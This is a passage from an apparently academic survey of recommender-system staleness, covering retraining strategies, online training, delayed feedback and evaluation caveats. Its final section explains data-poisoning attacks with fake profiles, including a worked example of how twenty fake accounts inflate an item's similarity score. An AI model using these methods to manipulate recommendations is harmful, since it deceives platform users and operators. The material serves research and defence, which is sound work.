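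These turnover figures probably overstate how much was new. The items seen on 28 May had an average of 2.5 interactions each, so whether many of them appeared on a particular day was a matter of chance. A video that steadily averages one view a day has about a 63% chance of appearing on any given day, so more than a third of such videos seen on the second day would be missing from the first. An item absent on 27 May may also have been in the model's training data from earlier in the week.

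Macro-AUC, which is AUC computed for each user and then averaged, fell, while NDCG@10 rose slightly. Zeng and colleagues attribute the rise to changes in the candidates and the click rate, and do not treat it as an improvement. NDCG can rise from one day to the next because the lists have become easier, even if the model is no better at ordering them. For example, if a user clicks one of four candidates, a random order has an expected NDCG of 0.64, but with one click among two candidates it is 0.82. The expected AUC is 0.5 in both cases.

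Binary cross-entropy shows the largest deterioration. It is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to what the user did, so lower is better. Zheng and colleagues use a version called normalised entropy, which divides this average by the score from always predicting the average click rate. A value below 1 means the model does better than that constant prediction. On the audit's figures, normalised entropy was about 0.963 on 27 May and 1.001 on 28 May. By the second day, the model scored no better than predicting a 52.5% chance of a click for every video. NDCG improved slightly, so an operator watching only that metric would have missed the decline.

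One pair of days cannot establish a rate of decay, since 28 May might have been unusual. The three training runs show how much the results depend on the model's random start, but not how much they vary from day to day. The model was also weak from the beginning, with a Macro-AUC of 0.553, compared with 0.5 for random ordering.

### Staleness curves

A staleness curve plots a model's accuracy against the time since it was trained. To measure this, researchers usually keep one model fixed, retrain another regularly, and test both on the same days.

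Industry teams have studied this loss of accuracy for more than a decade. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a model that predicts ad clicks on a site with over 750 million daily users. Handling data freshness better improved the model slightly, but much less than adding a valuable feature or choosing the right kind of model. For example, combining decision trees with logistic regression beat either method alone by more than 3%.

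In *Learning Cheap and Novel Flight Itineraries*, Karamshuk and Matthews (2018) tested how a model at the flight-search company Skyscanner performed without retraining. The model predicts which combinations of an outbound flight on one airline and a return flight on another will be among the ten cheapest results. Over six days, a model trained once lost an average of 0.3% in AUC per day, while a model retrained daily fluctuated but did better. AUC here means the area under a curve of cheap itineraries found against price requests made, so this figure isn't comparable with the Kuaishou figure.

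The flight model deals mainly with concept drift, because a flight on the same route and airline can be cheap on Monday and expensive on Thursday. Karamshuk and Matthews also trained models on equal-sized samples drawn from the previous N days. Performance first rose with N, levelled off between three and seven days, and fell beyond that. The company settled on a seven-day window.

Daily retraining made the model less stable. When the researchers converted the model into simple rules about which airlines to combine on which routes, about 12% of the rules disappeared from one day to the next and a similar number of new ones appeared. A traveller who saw a combination on Monday might be annoyed to find it gone on Tuesday. Skyscanner therefore kept each day's rules in use for one extra day.

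The broadest of these comparisons, *Empirical Analysis of Session-Based Recommendation Algorithms* (Ludewig, Mauro and colleagues, 2019), covers session-based recommenders, which use only the clicks in the current visit. The study trained them on two months of data and tested them on the following ten days. It compared keeping the original model throughout with retraining from scratch after each test day, with that day's data added. The table gives the average loss of accuracy without retraining for five of the thirteen methods, on logs from a shopping site (Diginetica) and from music listening shared on Twitter.

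| Method | Shopping, HR@20 | Music, HR@20 | Music, MRR@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session-based nearest neighbours | −1.9% | −23.4% | −14.3% |
| NARM (neural) | −1.8% | −35.1% | −70.3% |
| GRU4Rec (neural) | −2.8% | −46.0% | −74.1% |
| CSRM (neural, with neighbours) | −4.2% | −17.8% | −41.3% |
| Context trees | −8.0% | −50.5% | −86.0% |

No method lost the least accuracy on every dataset and measure. NARM had the smallest loss in hit ratio on shopping, and CSRM had the smallest on music. Nearest neighbours had the smallest loss in reciprocal rank on music. The nearest-neighbour methods were fairly consistent, losing 2% to 3% of their hit ratio on shopping and 23% to 29% on music. They are also quick to update. On a larger shopping dataset, preparing one took about 11 seconds, whereas training NARM took nearly four hours. A company could update a nearest-neighbour model every few minutes, so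 how fast it loses accuracy would hardly matter.

The test leaves out new items, one of the main sources of staleness. To keep the comparison fair, Ludewig and colleagues evaluated only items that appeared in the original training data, so the old model was not penalized for missing products launched during the ten days. On a site where people mostly want new arrivals, the loss of accuracy would be larger than the test shows.

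Parts of a recommender can also go out of date at different times. *SCaLRec* (2026) studies a design in which a server computes a representation of the user's interests and a phone reuses a stored copy to rank items. In tests on Foursquare check-ins, HR@10 and NDCG@10 fell steadily as the stored copy aged, and fell faster when the candidate list was also old. Retraining the ranking model may therefore not prevent stale recommendations if the stored inputs are old.

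### Why some catalogues age faster

How quickly a trained model loses accuracy depends heavily on how long items stay relevant. A news article may lose most of its readers within a day, before the model has collected enough clicks to rank it well, and a live stream can be over within an hour. Short videos and ads last somewhat longer but arrive in huge numbers. A shop can sell the same kettle for years, though its sales will jump when the price drops. A novel can attract readers for decades, and most of what a model has learned about it remains true. For news and books, this ordering is inferred from how long the items last, not from measurements of how quickly models lose accuracy.

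The music results suggest that item lifetimes alone don't predict how much accuracy a model will lose. Songs last longer than most products, yet the music models lost far more accuracy than the shopping models. Missing vectors cannot explain the larger loss, because the test excluded new songs. Ludewig and colleagues suggest short-lived listening trends as the cause.

Part of the difference may come from the amount of training data rather than from drift. In the standard versions of the two datasets, the music log has roughly four interactions per song and the shopping log about eight per product. Each retraining added a day of data without removing any, and extra data help most where data are scarcest. A retrained music model could therefore have improved even if listeners' habits had stayed the same. Dropping the oldest day whenever a new one is added would keep the amount of data constant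 and remove this effect.

The features a model uses also affect how quickly it loses accuracy. If two news sites have equally rapid turnover, a model that reads the text of each article should lose accuracy more slowly than one that relies on article IDs.

### Telling drift from daily noise

Accuracy varies from day to day even when a model isn't becoming outdated, because some days are easier to predict. Ludewig and colleagues note that an unchanged model can do better on the second test day than on the first. They therefore use the relative gap between the retrained and unretrained versions, which are tested on the same users and items each day. That gap measures the loss retraining can repair. If a storm makes both models inaccurate, the gap stays small even though users get poor recommendations, so the operator should also track the live model's accuracy.

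Repeating the comparison from several starting dates helps separate the effect of a model's age from the effects of a particular week. Operators should also compare Saturdays with Saturdays, since a model trained on Friday will otherwise appear to decay over the weekend and recover on Monday.

The same principle works in live tests. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) studies outdated items in a feed, which can appear even when the model is new. Users reported such items too rarely for a single A/B test to give a clear answer, so the researchers sampled items weekly for four weeks from both arms of each test and rated them for staleness. A change in the news affects both arms, so it does not count as an effect of the new system. In a separate two-month experiment, the researchers switched off their staleness filters for one group of users. The users who kept the filters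 dismissed fewer items and saw a slightly more varied feed.

Turnover statistics need their own baseline. An operator can measure this baseline by randomly splitting one day's interactions into two halves and computing the overlap and divergence between them. Nothing has drifted between the halves, so any difference comes from sampling. A difference between two days is evidence of drift only to the extent that it exceeds the baseline for samples of the same size.

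Late clicks can also look like a fall in interest. Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* (2019) explains that new ads, new users and changing audiences quickly make a model out of date, which is why such models train continuously on real-time data. But people often click on an ad some time after it appears. If half of all clicks arrive more than an hour after the ad is shown, the last hour of the log will contain too few clicks, and a model trained on it will predict too few. Fake clicks can cause the opposite error by making an item look suddenly popular.

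Once an operator is confident that accuracy has really fallen, the next step is to find out which factor changed. One way is to divide the test cases into groups, such as established items and new ones. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of cases and has accuracy $a_g$, the change from an earlier period to a later one is

$$\sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\,a_g + \sum_g w'_g\,(a'_g - a_g)$$

where the primes mark the later period. The first sum is the effect of a different mix of cases, and the second is the effect of changes within each group.

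Suppose the hit ratio is 0.30 for established items and 0.05 for new ones, and the share of new items rises from 10% to 30%. As in the earlier example with men and women, the change in mix alone lowers the average, from 0.275 to 0.225. If the operator measures 0.205, the further drop of 0.02 comes from changes within the groups. Concept drift is one likely cause, although the mix may also have changed inside a group, for example towards less popular established items. Retraining on recent clicks may recover that 0.02. It will do less to raise the hit ratio for new items if they keep arriving at the same rate, because each one is another case of cold start.

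## Updating a model and training it to tolerate change

Operators usually fix a stale model by retraining it on recent clicks, which they do in three ways. Full retraining builds a new model from scratch on the whole log or a recent part of it. Incremental training, also called fine-tuning, continues training the current model on new data only. Online training is incremental training done continuously. The model learns from interactions as they arrive, and the system copies the changed parameters to the serving machines at short intervals.

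| | Data used | What the model forgets | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | The whole log or a recent window | Whatever falls outside the window | Highest, and grows with the window |
| Incremental training | Interactions since the last update | Older patterns, a little with each update | Proportional to the new data |
| Online training | A live stream of interactions | Older patterns, continuously | Low per interaction, but the pipeline must run all the time |

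Suppose the video site logs a million interactions a day and updates its model every night for its first year. Incremental training processes each interaction once, or 365 million in total. Full retraining processes the whole log every night, from one million interactions on the first night to 365 million on the last, for a total of about 67 billion.

The drawback of this saving is forgetting. In the earlier example, Ben's vector was (0.8, 0.1) and the bread video scored 0.72 for him. If he watches only motorbike videos for a month, each update moves his vector towards the motorbike vector. The penalty on large vectors also shrinks his first number, and no new baking clicks push it back up. His vector might end up at (0.5, 0.7), which would lower the bread video's score to 0.45, although he may like baking as much as before. Full retraining on the whole log would still include his old click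 on the bread video.

### How much old data to use

Old data can also make a model worse. In *Retrieval and Distill*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a click model on logs from Tmall, a Chinese shopping site, and tested it on 11 and 12 November 2015. It did best when trained on data from 1 to 10 November, and adding earlier data lowered its AUC. The test days include a large annual sale, so they may resemble the previous months less than ordinary days would. Still, the result is consistent with Skyscanner's, where accuracy fell once the training window exceeded about a week.

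The researchers try to use the old data without this harm. For each new case, a search engine finds similar records in a fixed archive, and a neural network learns to summarise them. They train this network on old data and the rest of the model on recent data. They argue that the link between a case and its matches in the archive stays constant even when click rates change. This is true almost by definition, since the same query to the same archive returns the same records, but those records may not stay useful for predicting clicks. When they trained the archive-based model on old data alone, its AUC on the later test days was often around 0.5, no better than chance.

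A training window can also be too short. *Future Gradient Descent for Adapting the Temporal Shifting Data Distribution* (2022) describes daily updates on a 24-day log from Criteo, an advertising company. Over the last eight days, a neural click model updated on the newest day alone had an average AUC of 60.48%. Using the two newest days for each update raised this to 62.65%, and using five raised it to 66.15%.

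The five-day version started from the model of five days earlier and passed once through the five days of data mixed together, so each version had seen each record about once. The gain therefore probably comes from the mixing, which stops the newest day from dominating the finished model, rather than from more data. Updates took longer with more days of data, about 20 minutes with two days and 30 with three.

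### Why fine-tuning can lead at first and fall behind later

Yoo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring User-side Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems*, give a theoretical argument for combining fine-tuning with occasional full retraining. They consider a model trained on a large initial dataset of $m_0$ interactions, followed by $n$ updates with $m_1$ interactions each, where $m_1$ is much smaller than $m_0$. They then derive an upper limit on the model's error in the next period, beyond the error that even the best possible model would make. For both methods, the limit has the form

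$$2\sum_{t=0}^{n} w_t\,d_t + \text{learning error}$$

Here $d_t$ measures how much the data of period $t$ differ from those of the test period, and $w_t$ is the weight the method gives period $t$. $d_t$ has one part for covariate shift and one for concept drift. The concept-drift part is the extra loss a single model has when it must fit both periods instead of only one. Learning error comes from having a limited number of examples.

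Full retraining treats all interactions alike, so $w_t$ is simply period $t$'s share of the log. With fine-tuning, the influence of old data shrinks by a factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, at each update:

$$w_0 = \gamma^{n}, \qquad w_t = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{\,n-t} \quad \text{for } t \ge 1$$

In an experiment on MovieLens film ratings, the initial data make up 60% of the log and each update adds 4%. After six updates, full retraining gives the initial data a weight of 60/84, or 71%, and the newest data a weight of 5%. With $\gamma$ = 0.8, fine-tuning gives the initial data 26% and the newest data 20%. Fine-tuning therefore has the smaller drift term when older data differ more from the test period.

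Learning error, however, rises with repeated fine-tuning. Under full retraining, it is proportional to $\sqrt{\log m_0/(m_0 + n\,m_1)}$, which falls as data accumulates. Under fine-tuning, the influence of the large initial dataset fades, and the error comes to depend on $\sqrt{\log m_1/m_1}$, multiplied by a factor that depends on $\gamma$. For MovieLens, with about 500,000 initial ratings ($m_0$) and 33,000 per update ($m_1$), the two square roots are about 0.004 and 0.018 after six updates. A model that has been fine-tuned many times relies mostly on a few small batches, and the resulting error can eventually outweigh the advantage of recent data. Yoo and colleagues recommend fine-tuning until accuracy starts to fall, retraining from scratch, and then fine-tuning again.

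The argument compares two upper limits, so it shows which method has the better guarantee, but the method with the worse guarantee can still be more accurate in practice. It also assumes that older data differ more from current data, and seasonal shopping breaks this assumption. Last December's data may be a better guide to this December than November's, but after 52 weekly updates with $\gamma = 0.8$, a single week from last December has a weight of about two parts in a million.

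The experiments do not settle the question, because the paper gives contradictory results for them. In one passage, full retraining improves on a never-updated model by 9.01% on average, and fine-tuning by 4.61%. In another passage about the same chart, fine-tuning is 1.38% more accurate than full retraining on average, and more accurate in every case.

Yoo and colleagues also measured accuracy separately for men and women in the film data, and for buyers of small and large sizes in a clothing dataset. Updates improved average accuracy, but the gap between the groups persisted and in some cases widened. Penalizing the gap at each fine-tuning step reduced it by about 49% but lowered overall accuracy by 2.4%.

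### Online training at ByteDance

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) gives an influential early answer to the question of how often an operator should update a model. It describes a system from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that first trains a model on historical data in one pass. Once the model is in service, one stream carries the features of each recommendation and another carries users' actions. A program joins the two streams into training examples, and the system trains the model on them and sends the new parameters to the serving machines.

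Sending the whole model with every update would be impractical, since ByteDance's models take up several terabytes. But only a small fraction of users and items appear in the data in any one minute, so the system keeps a list of the vectors that have changed and sends only those, about once a minute. If 100,000 vectors of 1,024 numbers each change, the update is about 400 megabytes. The weights of the neural network, which all users share, change more slowly, and ByteDance updates them once a day, when traffic is low. The serving model therefore combines fresh vectors with network weights up to a day old, and Liu and colleagues saw no conspicuous loss from the mismatch. The system also deletes the vectors of users and items that have been inactive for a set time.

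To test the effect of the update interval, they used another Criteo dataset, with seven days of ad clicks. They trained a model on the first five days and used the last two to simulate service. They split those two days into 10, 50 or 100 consecutive pieces, tested the model on each piece before training on it, and compared the results with those of a model that stayed fixed after the fifth day.

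| Update interval | AUC with online training | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| About 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| About 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

On this dataset, updating the model hourly gave nearly all of the gain. Updating every five hours gained 0.24 percentage points over not updating, and updating every hour added another 0.12. Halving the interval to 30 minutes added only 0.02, which is not much larger than the reported variation of 0.005 to 0.008 points. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the interval should be as short as possible.

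They also ran a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models. On each of seven days, online training improved AUC by 14.0% to 18.1% over a batch-trained model. On the Criteo data, every gain was less than half a percent of the original AUC. The paper doesn't explain how it calculated the percentages or how old the batch-trained model was. If that model had gone several days without an update while ads came and went, it would have been easy to beat. The test is good evidence that online training helped this model, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret.

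### Purchases that arrive late

Models that predict purchases also face delayed feedback, the problem Twitter has with late ad clicks, but with longer delays. A user may click on a holiday package on Monday and book it on Thursday, after the model has trained on the click as a non-purchase.

Suppose 40 of every 1,000 clicks lead to a purchase, 20 on the same day and 20 over the following week. A model that trains every night on that day's clicks learns a purchase rate of 2% when the true rate is 4%. Waiting a week for complete labels would correct the rate, but the newest training data would always be a week old.

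A compromise is to record every click immediately as a non-purchase and add a second, positive record if a purchase follows. If traffic is steady and 4% of clicks lead to purchases, 1,000 clicks produce 1,040 records, of which 40 are positive, so the model learns a rate $q$ of 3.85%. The operator can recover the true 4% rate by computing $q/(1-q)$.

The correction works only while traffic is steady. Suppose a sale raises clicks from 1,000 one day to 5,000 the next, while the true purchase rate stays at 4%. The log for the second day has 5,000 negative records, 100 positive ones from same-day purchases and about 20 positive ones from late purchases on earlier clicks, so the corrected rate is 2.4%. The operator might conclude that visitors attracted by the sale are less interested in buying, although many of their purchases are still to come.

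Monolith also has to match a late purchase with the features the model used when it made the recommendation, so it gives every request a unique key. It keeps recent features in memory and moves older ones to disk, where it can still find them if someone buys after several days.

Non-purchases greatly outnumber purchases, so the system trains on only a sample of them. This makes purchases look too common, and the serving model has to correct its predictions. If training keeps one in ten non-purchases, for example, the odds of a purchase in the training data are ten times too high, and subtracting log 10 from the predicted log-odds removes the error.

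### Current practice

Large platforms now rarely use only one method. *ELBO_TDS* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes hourly or daily fine-tuning on newly collected data as common in industry. Fliggy, Alibaba's travel site, updates its standard purchase model on each day's traffic, according to *COTTI* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). Kuaishou trains its live-stream advertising system almost continuously, as described earlier. ByteDance still uses full training on historical data when engineers change a model's structure, because the old parameters may not fit the new structure.

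The right interval between updates depends on how quickly the catalogue changes, so a bookshop has less reason than a live-stream platform to pay for continuous updating. Frequent updates also let a passing trend, or an attacker's fake clicks, affect recommendations sooner. Zhu and colleagues warn that models which adapt quickly may lose long-term preferences. Several research groups have therefore changed the training to make models depend less on the latest data.

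### Forecasting the next day's data

Methods from continual learning, the study of models that learn a series of tasks, are designed to keep old knowledge while adding new. Some store a sample of old examples and mix it with new data. Others penalise a new model for departing from the old one's predictions, or combine several recent models into one. In recommendation, old knowledge is useful only if the old patterns come back, so a model with high retention, as defined earlier, may still predict tomorrow's clicks badly.

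*Future Gradient Descent for Adapting the Temporal Shifting Data Distribution* proposes to aim at tomorrow directly. Ideally, gradient descent would use the gradient (the direction in which the error changes fastest) for tomorrow's data, but those data don't exist yet. The method forecasts that gradient as a blend of the gradients from the last $b$ days:

$$m(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{b} a_i\,\nabla r_{t-i}(\theta)$$

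Here $\theta$ is the recommender's parameters, $\nabla r_{t-i}$ is the gradient of its error on the data from $i$ days before day $t$, and the weights $a_i$ come from a second, smaller neural network that takes a summary of each day's data as input. When the data for day $t$ arrive, the operator computes the true gradient and trains the small network to reduce the squared difference between the forecast gradient and the true one. The updated network then forecasts the next day's gradient, which the operator uses to train the recommender.

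The researchers compared this method with two continual-learning methods and with ordinary updates. The table gives the AUC for the same type of neural model on the 24-day Criteo log and a log of mobile ads from Avazu. All methods except the first used three days of data or the equivalent.

| Method | Criteo | Avazu |
|---|---|---|
| Newest day only | 60.48% | 73.99% |
| New data mixed with stored old examples | 61.83% | 71.93% |
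| Last three days together | 63.65% | 74.50% |
| Combination of recent models | 65.02% | 73.95% |
| Forecast gradient | 66.92% | 74.55% |

On the Criteo log, forecasting scored more than three percentage points higher than training on the last three days together, and each update took about 34 minutes instead of 30. On the Avazu log, the gain was only 0.05 points, well within the variation between runs. The researchers suggest that forecasting helps less on Avazu because its days differ less from one another. On both logs, storing old examples gave lower accuracy than using the last three days.

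The paper's theory explains when a forecast should help. It measures how far the model is from a local optimum on new data, using the average squared size of the gradient there, and shows that this is at most

$$2\delta^2 + \frac{2}{w^2}\,Q$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the gradient at which training stops, $w$ is the number of days used for evaluation, and $Q$ is the average squared error of the forecast. More training reduces $\delta$, but only a better forecast reduces $Q$. An ordinary update on the last $w$ days fits the same formula, with the gradient from $w$ days ago as its forecast for tomorrow. That would be a sensible guess if the data repeated every $w$ days, as they might with $w = 7$ on a site with a strong weekly rhythm.

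If the future is unrelated to the past, no method can improve on the ordinary update's guarantee by more than a constant factor. The gain therefore depends on drift that follows a pattern. Blending recent days also cannot prepare a model for an event unlike any of them, such as a storm warning that suddenly increases torch sales. The longest window tested was five days, too short to include the same weekday of the previous week, so a longer window might capture weekly patterns.

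### Training on simulated variation

Another approach is to make a model less sensitive to changes in its inputs. Zhu and colleagues developed ELBO_TDS for the shopping platform Shopee. They first measured how much features vary there, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). For most items, the average click rate over three days had a coefficient below 4. They also found that differences between the feature distributions on different days did not build up much over time. From this they inferred that users and items have a stable core, with temporary fluctuations around it.

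The click rates are less steady than "stable" suggests. With a coefficient of variation of 4, an item with a mean click rate of 2% would have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The finding that differences don't accumulate is better evidence for the hypothesis, but only over short periods, because the main dataset covers 40 days and can't show a slow change in taste over a year.

The method creates altered copies of each training example to imitate these fluctuations. It treats three types of feature differently:

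- For statistics such as click rates, it sorts the values into numbered bins and moves the value up or down by a few bins at random.
- For a user's history, it hides some of the past actions.
- For categories such as brand, it sometimes sets the category's vector to zero.

Each copy of an example changes only a random subset of its features, because changing all of them would make it no longer look like real data. If a jacket's click rate falls in bin 12, one copy might move it to bin 10, while another might move it to bin 13 and also shorten the user history.

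The model then minimises a combined loss:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\,(L_{\text{recon}} + L_{\text{prior}})$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ is the usual prediction error on the unaltered data. $L_{\text{prior}}$ is the squared distance between the vectors for the altered copies and their average, so the model learns to give similar vectors to the same jacket on a good day and a bad day. The model could minimize this term alone by giving every item the same vector. $L_{\text{recon}}$ prevents that by requiring the model to reconstruct the original features from the vector. Zhu and colleagues give the example of iPhone buyers, some of whom always want the newest iPhone whatever the price. A method that only groups similar users might lose that difference. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms.

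The extra loss terms matter more than the altered data. On KuaiRand, a public log of short videos, ordinary training predicted likes with an AUC of 0.9053. Training on the altered copies without the extra terms gave 0.9032, and the full method gave 0.9112. However, when the researchers computed AUC within each user's videos, even the full method reached only 0.519, barely above chance. On this dataset, the models mostly learned which users press "like" often, and learned little about which videos a particular user would like.

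The results on Shopee's own data are more convincing. In daily incremental training on a log of 28 billion examples, the method improved next-day AUC by 0.93% for clicks and 0.69% for purchases. The tests on a smaller Shopee log also included invariant learning methods, which look for patterns that hold equally in every period. These did worse than ordinary incremental training, probably because continuous change leaves no clear boundaries between periods.

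Shopee then ran a two-week live test, adding ELBO_TDS to two ranking stages of a system that already used incremental training. Sales value per user rose by 2.33%, and human ratings of relevance rose by 0.2%. When a major promotion began during the test, the ordinary system's accuracy fell sharply, while the system with ELBO_TDS remained steadier and recovered sooner. Part of the 2.33% may therefore come from the promotion, and the gain in ordinary weeks could be smaller.

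### Adjusting for promotions

Promotions are unusual among sudden changes because the operator knows the date in advance. COTTI, which Huang and colleagues built for Fliggy, uses that knowledge. During training, it encourages the model to give a user similar vectors in sale periods and at other times. It also gives less weight to sale-time examples that are far from the user's usual interests:

$$\omega = \exp\left(-1.5\,\frac{d-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

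Here $d$ is the squared distance between the item's vector and the vector for the user's ordinary history, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $d$ in the current batch of examples. If the values of $d$ for two examples differ by two standard deviations, the example with the smaller $d$ counts about 20 times as much. The formula is meant to reduce the effect of idle browsing during a sale, but it treats real purchases the same way. If someone who normally books economy flights buys a luxury hotel package, that purchase may have very little influence on the model.

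When the model is in service, COTTI also raises its predicted purchase probabilities around the peak of the sale. It adds a correction to the log-odds $h$:

$$h + \alpha(t)\tanh(\beta U)$$

The factor $\alpha(t)$ follows a bell curve centred on the announced peak, and $\beta$ is a constant. $U$ measures uncertainty, which the system estimates by making ten predictions with different parts of the network switched off and computing their variance. A correction of 0.3 would raise a predicted probability of 2.0% to about 2.7%. An equal correction to all candidates would not change their order, so any change in a user's list comes from differences in uncertainty. Because the correction can only raise a probability, it is unsuitable for a model that already predicts too many purchases.

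Huang and colleagues tested COTTI on over 100 million examples from the sale on 11 November 2025. Fliggy's standard model had an AUC of 0.7902. Two methods designed for delayed feedback reached 0.8010 and 0.8014, and COTTI reached 0.8127. The strongest competitor, a promotion model called TEN, reached 0.8101, which rose to 0.8123 with COTTI's score correction. Most of COTTI's lead over TEN therefore came from a correction that other models can use too. COTTI still predicted about 6% fewer purchases than users made.

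The test also measured the downside of giving unfamiliar choices less weight. Compared with a version that weighted all examples equally, COTTI found 0.34 percentage points more of the purchases in categories the user already knew, but 0.08 points fewer in categories new to the user. The loss is tiny, and Huang and colleagues give no margin of error for it, but one would expect such a loss from a method that favours old preferences, since a change in taste often begins with a purchase in a new category.

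### What a developer's live test can show

From 1 to 10 December 2025, Fliggy compared COTTI with HDR, its existing promotion model, on a quarter of live traffic. With COTTI, the purchase rate was 3.14% higher and revenue per thousand recommendations was 2.68% higher. Season and news affect both groups in an A/B test alike, so a well-run test can show that a new system did better than the old one on that site during that period.

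How much a test can show depends on what it compares. The Shopee test compared the same system with and without one addition, so the addition is the likely cause of the difference. The Fliggy test replaced one whole system with another and tells us nothing about TEN. In the offline test, TEN was more accurate than HDR and, with the same score correction, almost equal to COTTI, so a company deciding whether to replace TEN could not expect a gain of 3.14%.

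Users in the two groups can also affect each other's recommendations. If both models train on clicks from the whole site, the old model learns from clicks on items the new model selected, and the measured difference may be too small or too large. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not report how they assigned users, how many were in each group, or whether anything else changed at the same time. They also give no confidence intervals, so a reader cannot tell how much of the 3.14% might be due to chance.

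The developers of a method usually choose how long to test it and how to measure success, and they have little reason to publish a failure. Outside researchers can repeat an offline test if the data are public. Zhu and colleagues have released their code and a sample of the Shopee log, but nobody outside the company can repeat the live test.

Another limitation is the timing of the Fliggy test, which ended two days before the sale on 12 December. By that day the company had moved all of its traffic to COTTI. Keeping a small share of users on HDR for two more days would have tested the method on the kind of day it was designed for.

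## Fake behaviour in the training data

Retraining treats the newest clicks as evidence of what people want. In a poisoning attack, an attacker adds false clicks to this data, usually through fake profiles, which are accounts the attacker creates or controls. These accounts view, buy or rate chosen items, and the model trains on their actions along with everyone else's. Researchers also call this shilling. An attacker can also alter an item's text or pictures, but fake profiles work even on a model that uses neither.

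### Aims, knowledge and budget

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks by aim. A promotion attack pushes a chosen item into users' lists, and a demotion attack pushes one out. Sellers have an obvious motive for both. An untargeted attack makes recommendations worse in general, which would mainly benefit a competing platform.

Most research concentrates on promotion. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*, treat demotion as a special case of it, because a list has a fixed number of places and an attacker can push a rival's product out by promoting other items. The higher the rival's product ranks, the more items the attacker must promote. In a top-10 list, removing the product in tenth place takes one promoted item, and removing the product in first place takes ten.

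Studies also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, start with the worst case for the operator, an attacker who has every rating and knows the algorithm and its settings. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, point out that ratings on sites such as Amazon and Yelp are public, so an attacker can collect them with a simple program. The model is harder to obtain. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' study sees all users' histories but not the model, gets little feedback and doesn't know when the operator retrains. Such an attacker can train a substitute model, design fake profiles that work on it, and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that the profiles also work on the real model.

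The attack budget limits the number of fake profiles and the number of filler items in each, which are the items a profile interacts with besides the target. Papers give the number of fake profiles as a percentage of real users. On a platform with a million users, 1% means 10,000 accounts and 0.05% means 500. Researchers usually allow 20 to 50 filler items per profile, because an account that has rated thousands of things looks suspicious. Filler items make the profile look ordinary, but they also produce much of the attack's effect.

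### How twenty accounts change a similarity

An item-based recommender may use cosine similarity, as in the first example of the video site. If a popular video has 100 viewers and the attacker's target video has 10, with one viewer in common, their similarity is 1/√(100 × 10), or about 0.03. The attacker then has 20 fake users view both videos.

| What the fake users do | Calculation | Similarity |
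|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/√(100 × 10) | 0.03 |
| View only the target | 1/√(100 × 30) | 0.02 |
| View both videos | 21/√(120 × 30) | 0.35 |
| View both, but the popular video began with 10,000 viewers | 21/√(10,020 × 30) | 0.04 |

With a similarity of 0.35, the target can outrank a video that real viewers of the popular one also watched. For example, if another video had 100 viewers before the attack and 30 of them had also watched the popular one, its similarity would have been 0.30. The model would now recommend the target first to fans of the popular video.

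Fake users who view only the target lower its similarity to the popular video, because they add viewers who haven't watched the popular video. The last row shows that the attack is harder when the popular video has a larger audience. With 10,000 viewers on the popular video, the attacker would need about 1,400 fake users to raise the similarity to 0.35.

Matrix factorisation has a similar property. Fang and colleagues work out how much an item's vector moves when a fake user's rating of that item changes slightly. If each vector has only one number, their result becomes

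$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial w} = \frac{z}{\lambda + \sum_u x_u^2 + z^2}$$

where $y$ is the item's number, $w$ the fake rating, $z$ the fake user's number, $x_u$ the numbers of the real users who rated the item, and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty on large vectors. With every user's number and $\lambda$ set to 1, raising the fake rating by one point moves an item with ten real ratings by 1/12, or 0.083. An item with a thousand real ratings moves by only 0.001.

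### From fixed recipes to optimised profiles

The first attacks built fake profiles by fixed rules. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the research to 2004, when studies appeared on two kinds of profile. Both give the target a top rating and rate a random selection of filler items. Random profiles draw the filler ratings from the distribution of all ratings on the site, while average profiles keep each rating close to that item's average, which requires more knowledge but looks more natural. On a site that logs only clicks, the two are the same because there are no ratings to choose. Bandwagon profiles, which followed in 2005, include some very popular items among the fillers to create the kind of link in the example above.

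These recipes ignore how the recommender works. The next generation of attacks treats the choice of fake data as an optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\max_{D_M}\; A(\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta;\, D \cup D_M)$$

Here $D$ is the real data, $D_M$ the fake data, $L$ the recommender's ordinary training loss, and $A$ a measure of the attacker's success. At the lower level, the operator trains the model on the real and fake data together, which produces the parameters $\theta^*$. At the upper level, the attacker chooses the fake data that lead to the $\theta^*$ with the highest $A$. The same form covers all three aims. For example, $A$ is the target's hit ratio among real users for promotion, and the loss of accuracy for untargeted damage.

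Finding the best fake profiles exactly is computationally infeasible. Testing even one change to a profile requires retraining the model, and ratings must be whole numbers. The hit ratio also changes only when the target item enters or leaves a user's recommendation list, so gradient descent cannot optimize it directly. Most of these attacks have therefore used approximations.

Li and three colleagues applied the two-level form to matrix factorisation in 2016. According to Fang and colleagues, Li's group tried to shift the predicted rating for every user-item pair without a rating. This wastes effort on predictions that no user sees. For example, raising a predicted rating from 2 to 3 does not get an item recommended if it needs 4.5 to make the list.

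Fang and colleagues aimed at the lists themselves. They replaced the hit ratio with a smooth quantity to minimise, leaving out a term that limits the number of filler items:

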